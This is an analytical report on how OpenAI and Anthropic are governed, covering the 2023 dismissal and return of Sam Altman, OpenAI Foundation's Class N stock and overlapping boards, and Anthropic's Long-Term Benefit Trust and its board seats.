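OpenAI's directors had the authority to choose the chief executive but could not make anyone work for that person, and without the company's staff they would have had little to govern.

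An engineer who resigns alone risks a salary and valuable equity, and the board can ignore the protest. If nearly everyone threatens to leave and a rich company has offered them all jobs, each person risks far less, and the board can't replace them all. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", so the letter doesn't prove that 747 people would have left. Some may have signed because their colleagues had, but the directors could not find out how many would leave without risking the company.

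Microsoft also controlled much of what OpenAI needed to operate. It supplied custom-built supercomputers, and a substantial part of its investment is believed to have come as credit for its cloud services. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft had a license to use and sell OpenAI's technology as well. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued similar work with the computers and many of the legal rights already in place.

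The board's last resort was to refuse to resign and let the company collapse, since nobody had the votes to remove the directors. According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. In principle she had a point, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and had no duty to keep a business alive in all circumstances. But a collapse would probably have moved much of the research to Microsoft, where stockholders elect the directors and no charity could stop a release.

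The board weakened its position by explaining so little. It asked employees to accept the loss of a popular leader based on one vague accusation, and it gave its largest investor no more detail. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The directors had a 52-page memo but did not use it to defend their decision publicly. Publishing the memo could have exposed Murati and led to a lawsuit, but a short account of two or three well-documented incidents might have given some employees a reason to wait.

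The board also had no successor whom the staff would follow. Its first choice, Murati, signed the letter against it, and Shear came from outside the company when most of the staff had already turned against the board. Employees could follow Altman to Microsoft, where they had been promised jobs, or stay at OpenAI under a chief executive they didn't know and directors they distrusted. A successor who already had the senior researchers' support might have divided the staff.

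Sutskever said he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called his support for Altman's return "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

### Employees and suppliers with a stake in the profits

Hart and Zingales use the term *amoral drift* for a company's gradual loss of its social commitments, which they blame on ordinary shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes a different source, the *superstakeholder*. This is an employee or supplier who has a large stake in future profits and whose work or resources the company can't do without.

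A salaried employee usually prefers a stable company, because a risky strategy could leave them unemployed while most of any gain goes to the owners. An employee with shares has more reason to accept risk, because they benefit if the strategy succeeds, and a skilled AI researcher can easily find other work if it fails. Microsoft was in a similar position, as an investor that also supplied the computing power. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can only vote or sell their shares, the employees and Microsoft could also stop the work.

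The share sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, a stake worth $1 million at the earlier price was now worth about $2.8 million. Aprill and colleagues think the employees' letter might have meant more if its signatories had not hoped to profit from the company's value.

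The chapter presents its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation, and its theory explains the reaction to the dismissal better than the dismissal itself. WilmerHale found that the directors had not been objecting to the pace of development or to an unsafe product. Toner had written soon after the dismissal that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. The employees had a financial motive, but that does not show it was their main one. They may have liked Altman, distrusted directors they hardly knew or feared for their research. Sutskever, who also had equity, testified that he was not worried about losing it.

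The chapter suggests paying employees differently, for example by giving them more shares if the company meets safety targets over three years. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that was itself starting to put profit first would be a poor judge. An outside body such as Anthropic's Trust would be better, according to the chapter. Some dangers would also appear long after the three years had passed.

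Another proposal is to raise cash through bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, or through cheap debt that turns into equity if it abandons them. The company could then pay employees and suppliers in cash instead of shares. But few investors would buy such bonds in the amounts an AI company needs.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, argued in a December 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need such large cash investments (quoted in Fried and Reiter (2026), *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Founders can write strict rules before the first investment, but they will need more money later. Investors who dislike how the board has used its powers can then refuse to provide it or demand new terms.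 On the Monday after the dismissal, Nadella was already calling for changes to OpenAI's governance (Jones (2023), *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

Tallarita concluded that good corporate governance could help for a time but that governments would have to take responsibility for AI safety. His argument doesn't depend on employees being greedy, and it would apply even if OpenAI had paid them only in cash. It would be weaker for a company that could fund its research from profits.

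### Was the structure at fault, or the directors?

If the dismissal was unjustified, its reversal may have been a good outcome. The directors had relied heavily on second-hand evidence, had not heard Altman's side and did not answer to any electorate. In that case, the employees corrected a mistake that nobody else could have corrected quickly. WilmerHale's view that Altman's conduct did not require his removal gives this reading some support.

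A board need not prove misconduct to dismiss a chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. He assumed that the facts Musk's side alleged were true. Aprill and colleagues, who were not witnesses, thought the directors were doing their duty in dismissing Altman if they could no longer supervise him. The sworn accounts of Toner, McCauley and Murati make it credible that they could not, though the accounts don't settle every incident. The employees had not seen the evidence when they signed the letter calling for Altman's return, so they would probably have resisted even a well-founded dismissal.

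Others think the structure was sound but the directors used it badly. MacLellan (2023) wrote during the crisis that the board appeared to be massively bungling the dismissal. The directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo, raised the concerns with Altman, agreed on a successor and prepared a fuller explanation. Fried and Reiter go further, arguing that the directors harmed both the investors and their own mission.

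Moving more cautiously would also have been risky. Sutskever believed that Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them, and a longer inquiry would have meant telling more people. The addition of one new director could also have ended the majority. But the need for secrecy before the vote does not explain why the board stayed silent afterward, and the directors could have chosen a successor more carefully without telling the whole company. The directors' mistakes probably explain why the dismissal collapsed within five days.

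The 2019 documents let the board dismiss a chief executive without asking investors or staff. In practice, to make Altman's dismissal last, the board would have had to persuade senior researchers to stay and Microsoft to keep supplying computing power, and both had reasons to want him back. A more skillful board might have managed this, but only by bargaining with Microsoft, the investor whose influence the structure was supposed to limit.

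## How the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes directors since 2025

After Altman returned in November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board still had the power to dismiss him, and investors reportedly objected. OpenAI responded with a plan to end nonprofit control, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The plan failed, but the structure OpenAI adopted instead in October 2025 gave the nonprofit less power than it had used to remove Altman.

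### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would run the whole business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have held only the powers of a minority stockholder.

OpenAI could not settle its restructuring with investors alone, because state attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing the plan on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to help. She worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 California nonprofits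 and community groups opposed the plan, and Musk sued to stop it.

Musk also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported in February that the company might give the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. A body with the sole power to choose directors can keep out an unwelcome buyer, whether or not it protects the mission.

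On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI also planned to remove the limits on investors' profits, because it thought they had suited a world with one dominant AI developer but not one with many. In a letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) said its board had made the decision after consulting civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

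The campaigners at Not For Private Gain objected that the Foundation's control was not enough, because the old for-profit company had to put the mission first and an ordinary public benefit corporation does not. The attorneys general partly met this objection by obtaining a rule under which the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On everything else, including lobbying, the directors can balance the two.

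Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their agreement on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a parallel statement the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions. They include requirements that a majority of the company's directors be independent, that a second Foundation director stay off the company's board, and that the company report publicly on its mission every year. Members of the Foundation's board must also be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter.

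The group called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan but "a significant downgrade" from the 2019 structure. The nonprofit used to manage the business itself and now chooses the company's directors, who supervise its managers.

### OpenAI's Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors because it holds the company's Class N stock, in addition to ordinary shares.

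According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as "sole". Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock.

Because the two holdings are separate, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and co-author Orson Aguilar warned that this would surprise many investors when OpenAI sells shares to the public. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, unions and philanthropic groups. They want the federal securities regulator to delay the listing until OpenAI has explained the risks of its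 structure. Their complaint is partly about protecting investors, but a mission-minded founder would want this feature because it lets the Foundation raise cash for its charitable work without losing control of the company.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission;
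- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that votes in elections of directors, apart from certain Class B shares;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that does particular harm to the Class N holder.

Most of these approvals protect the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Without them, the company could issue Class N stock to a friendly investor, or create a new class of voting stock, and the Foundation would no longer choose the board alone. The list does not include hiring or dismissing a chief executive, setting a budget or signing a large contract. On these matters the Foundation can act only through the directors it picks, although its Safety and Security Committee has separate powers over model releases.

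### How other stockholders can remove a director

Stockholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites Article V of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain interprets the vote as including the Foundation's ordinary shares, which would make it harder to remove a director the Foundation supports.

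The larger the Foundation's stake, the harder it is for the other stockholders to remove a director without its support. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If each share has one vote on a removal and everyone votes, the other stockholders had 74% of the votes and needed 66.7% to remove a director over the Foundation's opposition. Holders of nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation would have had to support the removal. Microsoft could have blocked it by siding with the Foundation, and so could any group with about 7.4% of the shares.

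The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI Group falls when the company issues stock to raise money. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the stake would have dropped to 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares. The other stockholders would then need the votes of about 86% of the shares outside the Foundation to remove directors. If the Foundation sold its whole stake, they would need only two-thirds. The Foundation could still appoint every director, as Bracy points out, but it would have no votes to cast against their removal.

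Even if investors acted together, they could not take over the board by removing directors. The company had nine directors in early November 2026, so investors could remove only three in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain notes that without the annual limit, investors could in theory dismiss every new director they disliked.

Investors' limited power to remove directors still matters because they could use it against the directors who most often put the mission ahead of profit, and the other directors would notice. The Foundation could keep appointing replacements with the same views, but it might struggle to find good candidates for seats that investors kept emptying.

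### From a vote at the Foundation to a new chief executive

In 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive itself. That decision now belongs to the board of OpenAI Group, and it seems to need a larger majority. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to support dismissing a chief executive. The newsletter took this from court documents by David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk.

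This evidence is second-hand. The newsletter reported that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to keep his job, which does not fit the size of the board. In May 2026 the company had six nonemployee directors, so four could have dismissed him and he would have needed the support of three. Two would have been enough only if his own vote counted.

Altman was the only employee among the nine directors on the board of November 2026. If the rule covers only nonemployees, six of the other eight would have had to vote for his dismissal, so any three could have blocked it.

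The Foundation can overcome three holdouts on the company's board by replacing them. The Foundation's own board has eleven members, so six can carry a vote at a full meeting if it decides by simple majority. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board. Suppose they and four directors who sit on both boards want to remove Altman, while the other four nonemployee directors want to keep him. The four who sit on both boards are two short of the six votes needed at the company. But all six can vote at the Foundation, where together they can replace two of Altman's supporters on the company's board with new nonemployee directors. If both new directors agree with them, the company's board has enough votes to remove Altman.

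The six could also remove Altman from the company's board, but he would stay chief executive until that board voted to dismiss him.

If the dispute concerned safety or security, the new directors could consider only the mission. In most other disputes they could also consider what his departure would cost stockholders. OpenAI has not published a definition of a safety and security issue. If a chief executive hid alarming test results, that would presumably count as one. It is much less clear that a general lack of candor, which was the complaint in 2023, would count.

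The procedure is slower than the one used in 2023 and harder to keep secret. Altman would learn of the plan to remove him by the time the Foundation removed two of his supporters. Unless their replacements were ready to vote that day, employees and investors would have time to rally behind him, as they did in 2023.

A successor to Altman may be easier to find now than in 2023. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* (April 2026) reports that some stockholders have privately suggested Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Taylor responded by praising Altman. But investors already know Taylor, whereas they did not know Emmett Shear in 2023.

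### The same people on both boards

The worked example depends on six Foundation directors being willing to overrule the board of the company, OpenAI Group. But nine of the eleven Foundation directors OpenAI listed in early November 2026 also sit on that board, and they are its only members. The business ties in the table come from Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, which predates Christiano's appointment.

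| Foundation director | On the company's board? | Business tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes, as chair | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
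| David Vélez | Yes | Runs the bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No, observer without a vote | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No, observer without a vote | Joined after the review |

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. The directors of 2023 complained that they could not trust what the chief executive told them, and a separate board that met a few times a year might know even less. Directors who approve the company's budgets and read its internal reports are better placed to notice a problem, and they can raise it at the company before anyone has to consider removals.

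Not For Private Gain replies that people who serve on both boards have divided loyalties. As Foundation directors they owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public, but as company directors they must also consider stockholders. If most of them put the company first, the group argues, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors would be "effectively meaningless" as a check and would mainly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. Nolan reported in February 2025 that OpenAI wanted a similar defense against Musk.

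The overlap is most damaging when the company's directors are at fault. If they approved something reckless, the Foundation's board would have to decide whether to remove them, and nine of its eleven members would have taken part in the original decision. Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need four of those nine to change their minds. Kolter attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI could have avoided this problem and kept most of the benefit of shared knowledge by giving other Foundation directors the same role.

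The agreement with the California Attorney General addresses the conflict mainly through training. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties to each, taught by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer, who works for the business that the Foundation supervises. The course may help directors who want to keep their roles separate, but it cannot give the Foundation an independent view if most of that view comes from the nine people who sit on both boards.

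### Which directors count as independent

OpenAI describes every Foundation director except Altman as independent. Under the agreement, an independent director of the company must not be an employee or manager and must have no relationship that could compromise the director's judgment. The company's board decides whether a relationship could do so.

That leaves much of the judgment to the people concerned. Not For Private Gain lists business ties for five of the eight nonemployee directors. If those ties counted as compromising, only three of the nine directors would be independent, and OpenAI would have broken its promise of an independent majority. The group rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" but accepts that it meets the requirement if independence only means not working for the company.

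The directors' ties to OpenAI differ a good deal. Vince and Vélez have little obvious reason to fear a delay to one of OpenAI's models, because a large bank that buys AI software can probably find another supplier. Taylor's and D'Angelo's businesses build products on the models and could gain from faster releases. None of this shows that any director has voted badly, but outsiders could judge OpenAI's reasons for calling each director independent if it published them.

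Altman's investments also raise concerns about conflicts of interest. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI but has stakes in hundreds of startups, some of which have struck lucrative deals with the company. Mint reports that he recently asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion company that was running short of cash. He is one of Helion's largest investors. The directors in 2023 worried about how little they knew of his investments, and the next board promised to address this. Public companies usually bar top executives from holding significant stakes in outside ventures. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict of interest policy. By September 2026, it had also not confirmed who sat on the committees of independent directors that the agreement requires for audit, pay and nominations.

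### The second director outside the company's board

The attorneys general gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second Foundation director, besides Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board. Vélez and Vince joined the Foundation's board in July, but they did not count toward this requirement because they also joined the company's board. In September, OpenAI appointed Christiano to the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, with only an observer role at the company.

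Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit research group and advised the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would keep his government role but would not use it to work on matters involving OpenAI or to evaluate models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

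Christiano's appointment keeps the promise as Jennings's office announced it, which was that at least two Foundation directors, counting Kolter, would stay off the company's board. It may not satisfy the agreement with Bonta, which refers to at least one "current" director besides Kolter who "will serve only on" the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the directors serving on both boards should have left the company's. OpenAI supported that reading when it promised on its website that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. The Foundation mentioned its commitments to the attorneys general when it announced the appointment, but did not claim to have fulfilled this one.

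Still, the term was meant to put another person without a company role on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's arrival does that. Not For Private Gain had asked in November 2025 for a new, independent director with relevant expertise. Taking an existing Foundation director off the company's board would also have reduced the overlap, by leaving that board with one fewer member who also supervises the company. Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors now have no company role, so the change improves the Foundation's knowledge of safety more than it changes the likely result of a vote.

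### Staff and the first public report

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. They included the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the Foundation's grants for making society more resilient to AI, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences grants. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it supervise the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

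The Foundation is not limited by money. Its stake was worth roughly $200 billion by then, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. OpenAI Group must also provide employees, research and access to its models free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Not For Private Gain rates the company as potentially noncompliant here too. That rating may blame the wrong party, because the company has to help only when the Foundation asks, and the detailed contract between them is private. If the Foundation has no staff for supervision, that is most likely because its directors have not demanded any. This explanation fits Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial, where he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".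 A chair who sees the Foundation that way has little reason to hire people to check the company's work.

The Foundation's wealth may also affect how it supervises OpenAI Group. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more stock if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. The Foundation would spend the proceeds on charity, so its directors could favor growth and sincerely believe they were serving the mission.

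Outsiders were supposed to learn more from the company's yearly public report on its progress toward the mission. The agreement sets no exact date for the first report, but "at least annually" implies that it is due by late October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain how directors on both boards handle conflicts, whether the Foundation has its own lawyers, and what staff the company has provided. The group also wants confirmation that the Class N stock's powers will survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief told employees to expect in 2027 or sooner.

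Bonta's office can question directors and managers at the regular meetings without waiting for the report, although nothing about those meetings is public. According to Bracy, the office also confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI, in reply to a public records request, that it was investigating OpenAI.

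## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's directors, but they don't sit on the board or own any part of the business. At OpenAI, by contrast, nine of the eleven people who can replace the directors are directors themselves.

Anthropic says its first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and replaced the committee with the Trust.

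### What Class T stock allows the trustees to do

The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which is now a single share, according to the Financial Express. Its holder can elect and remove the Class T directors, who have a majority of the board's authorized seats. If some of those seats are vacant, Class T directors may be a minority of the people serving on the board. The share carries no right to profits and generally no vote on other stockholder matters, according to NDTV Profit.

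Before the listing, the certificate of incorporation stopped the company from outnumbering the Trust's directors by adding seats. The company needed the Trust's consent to change the size of the board, unless it added seats and gave the Trust at least half of the new ones. An expansion from five seats to seven, with one new seat for the Trust, met that condition and left the Trust with four of the seven seats.

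The Trust could not veto a sale of the company. It had a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions, according to Fried and Reiter, whereas OpenAI Group needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval to sell itself. (A table in their paper also credits the Trust with a veto over changes to Anthropic's public benefit, but their text contradicts it.)

The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation. Fried and Reiter point out that this duty never requires the trustees to ignore profit, and that they could always put profit first. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has only its mission to consider. Anthropic's trustees are therefore less likely than the foundation to clash with investors, but they also have more freedom to yield to them.

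Anthropic had extreme events in mind for the trustees and did not expect them to take part in ordinary commercial decisions. In 2023 it gave the example of making sure that executives have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor reaches the market first.

To do that, the trustees need to know what is happening inside the company. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or when a request would take clearly unreasonable effort for little benefit. The right is most useful when trustees already know what to ask for, because they can't request an alarming test result they have never heard of.

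### How the Trust's share of the board grew

Anthropic gave the Trust its seats in stages. The company argued that young firms often work best with few people to satisfy, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct an experimental design. It said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Each stage had a deadline, but the Trust would get its seats earlier if the company raised enough money.

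| Trust's seats | Deadline | Funding milestone | Right took effect | Seat filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | None | None | 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 |
| Two of five | May 2026 | $5 billion | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 |
| Three of five | 24 May 2027 | $6 billion, plus eight months | November 2024 | Probably Chris Liddell, February 2026, on a larger board |
| Four of seven | None | None | By April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 |

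The milestones come from Fried and Reiter, and the 2024 dates come from *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The eight months began on the day the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, so the board must have made that determination around March 2024.

Anthropic raised money so quickly that the Trust gained the right to choose a majority of the board two and a half years before the deadline. But the trustees were slow to elect directors. They had planned to elect the first in the fall of 2023, but the company didn't announce Kreps, a technology entrepreneur, until the following May. Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined the board ten months after the Trust gained its second seat.

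The directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, with the appointment of Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control*). By then the Trust had been entitled to choose a majority for about 17 months.

The Trust was short of members for much of this time, which may explain part of the delay. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained that the Trust had not replaced two trustees who had left, or filled a departed director's seat. Good candidates may also have been hard to find. Founders and investors kept a majority on the board for more than a year after the certificate allowed the trustees to end it.

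### Who elected whom

Anthropic's announcements say the Trust chose Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, but they don't make clear who the fourth Trust director was in April 2026. Fried and Reiter give one answer, and the October account by the LessWrong writer loops implies another.

| Director in April 2026 | Joined | Elected by, according to Fried and Reiter | Elected by, as loops's account implies |
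|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Co-founder | Common stockholders | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Co-founder | The Trust | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi, venture capitalist | 2023 | Preferred stockholders | Preferred stockholders |
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | The Trust | The Trust |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | The Trust | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Common stockholders | The Trust |
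| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | The Trust | The Trust |

Whether Daniela Amodei held a Trust seat matters because she is the chief executive's sister and one of the managers the board supervises. If she did, only three of the seven directors were outsiders the Trust had chosen.

Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who worked in the first Trump White House. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment, it mentioned the Trust only in a general sentence about how the board is elected, and quoted Daniela Amodei but no trustee. This supports Fried and Reiter's version.

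Anthropic's wording two months later supports the other. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust "now" made up a majority. If Daniela Amodei had held a Trust seat all along, the Trust's directors would already have been a majority in May 2025, when she, Kreps and Hastings were three of the five directors.

The earlier board of five may explain the confusion. From November 2024 the Trust had the right to elect three directors, and preferred and common stockholders could elect one each. When Hastings joined, the other four directors were Kreps, Razavi and the two Amodeis. The common stockholders had only one seat, so one of the Amodeis must have held one of the Trust's seats. The trustees had either elected a founder or, more likely, left one in place until the board grew and the common stockholders gained a second seat.

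By October 2026 one of the Trust's directors had left, according to loops. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report on the 26 October filing, names Hastings as lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. The director who left was therefore probably Kreps.

### The trustees and their independence

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a yearlong search. By late October 2026, nine people had served as trustees, and four of them were then in office.

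| Trustee | Background | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist, former dean of science at Harvard | Since October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Ran the RAND Corporation | 2023 to December 2023 |
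| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Runs the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Runs the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | January to August 2026 |

The dates for the newest members come from The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. A Delaware trust company also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the Trust under Delaware law.

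Announced arrivals and departures show that the Trust has not had five trustees at any time since Matheny left in December 2023, although Weinberg and Pau (2026) called five the usual number in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Trust had three trustees for parts of 2024 and 2026. If it decides by simple majority, two people could then have chosen most of the directors of a company that investors valued at $965 billion.

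The Trust has also lost its specialist in AI safety. Anthropic promised trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was the only one of the first five trustees whose main work was AI safety research, and none of the current four has that background. They can consult experts but may find it harder to tell when the company's own researchers are wrong.

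Trustees hold no equity and don't share in profits. In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic described their pay as compensation for time and service only. Weinberg and Pau put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Because this pay doesn't rise with the share price, a trustee loses no money by supporting a costly delay. But terms last only one year, and a trustee who wants to be reappointed has a reason to maintain good relations with the other trustees, who must consult the company about appointments.

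Cuéllar's departure is a more serious test of independence. Anthropic (2026) announced him as a trustee on 21 January. In August, Anthropic said he had stepped down from the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He left to work for the leaders he had supervised through the directors he helped choose.

Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favored the company while he was a trustee. Still, rules against owning shares do little good if a trustee can hope for an executive job, since AI companies usually give their executives shares. A waiting period of a year or two between the two roles would reduce the problem. Cuéllar moved directly from trustee to executive, so either the Trust had no such rule or someone waived it.

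### Why four votes out of seven might not have been enough

Before the listing, a clause in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation limited the power of the Trust's directors. Some board decisions could require the support of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors then serving. The clause applied to matters listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement, a private contract between the company and its investors.

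The Trust's four directors made up 57% of the seven-member board, so on those matters they needed a fifth vote unless Razavi, the preferred stockholders' director, sided with them. If she agreed, an ordinary majority was enough.

| Directors serving | Chosen by the Trust | Trust's share | Votes needed for 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Three | 60% | Four |
| Seven | Four | 57% | Five |
| Six, with a Trust seat vacant | Three | 50% | Four |
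| Six, with another seat vacant | Four | 67% | Four |

The first row probably explains the odd figure of 61%. On the original board of five, the Trust's three directors would have had 60% of the votes, just below the threshold. Investors seem to have accepted a board that the Trust could control and then made sure that its directors could not settle certain questions alone.

Fried and Reiter note that the private contract could in theory have covered every major decision, in which case the Trust's directors could have blocked proposals but not passed them. Or it could have covered only a few financial matters, such as new debt. Outsiders can't tell whether it covered dismissing the chief executive.

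It is unclear whether the rule survived the November 2026 listing. If it did, it almost certainly changed, because it depended on a director elected by preferred stockholders. NDTV Profit describes five new classes of common stock, with the founders' shares carrying a majority of the votes for every seat the Trust doesn't control. Investors no longer seem to have a director of their own, which would leave that half of the rule without a purpose. The new documents could still require a large board majority for some decisions. If they require 61%, the Trust's four directors would need a vote from a director the founders helped elect.

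### From the trustees to the chief executive

The trustees cannot themselves dismiss anyone who works for the company, but new directors could dismiss the chief executive, tie executives' pay to safety work or refuse to approve a weaker safety policy. The threat of removal may also influence directors who want to keep their seats. According to Fried and Reiter, the Trust can apparently remove its directors at any time without giving a reason, although the trust agreement might restrict this.

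Suppose all seven seats are filled and the trustees have lost confidence in Dario Amodei. Two of the Trust's directors want to dismiss him, and the other two want him to stay. The three directors outside the Trust's control, including both Amodeis, also support him. The trustees remove the two Trust directors who want him to stay and elect replacements, and the Trust's four directors then vote together to dismiss him.

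Under Delaware's default rules, removing Dario Amodei as CEO would take four votes, whether all seven directors attend or he leaves the room and six remain. If the directors not chosen by the Trust oppose removal, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote for it. If Daniela Amodei also withdrew, three votes out of five would be enough.

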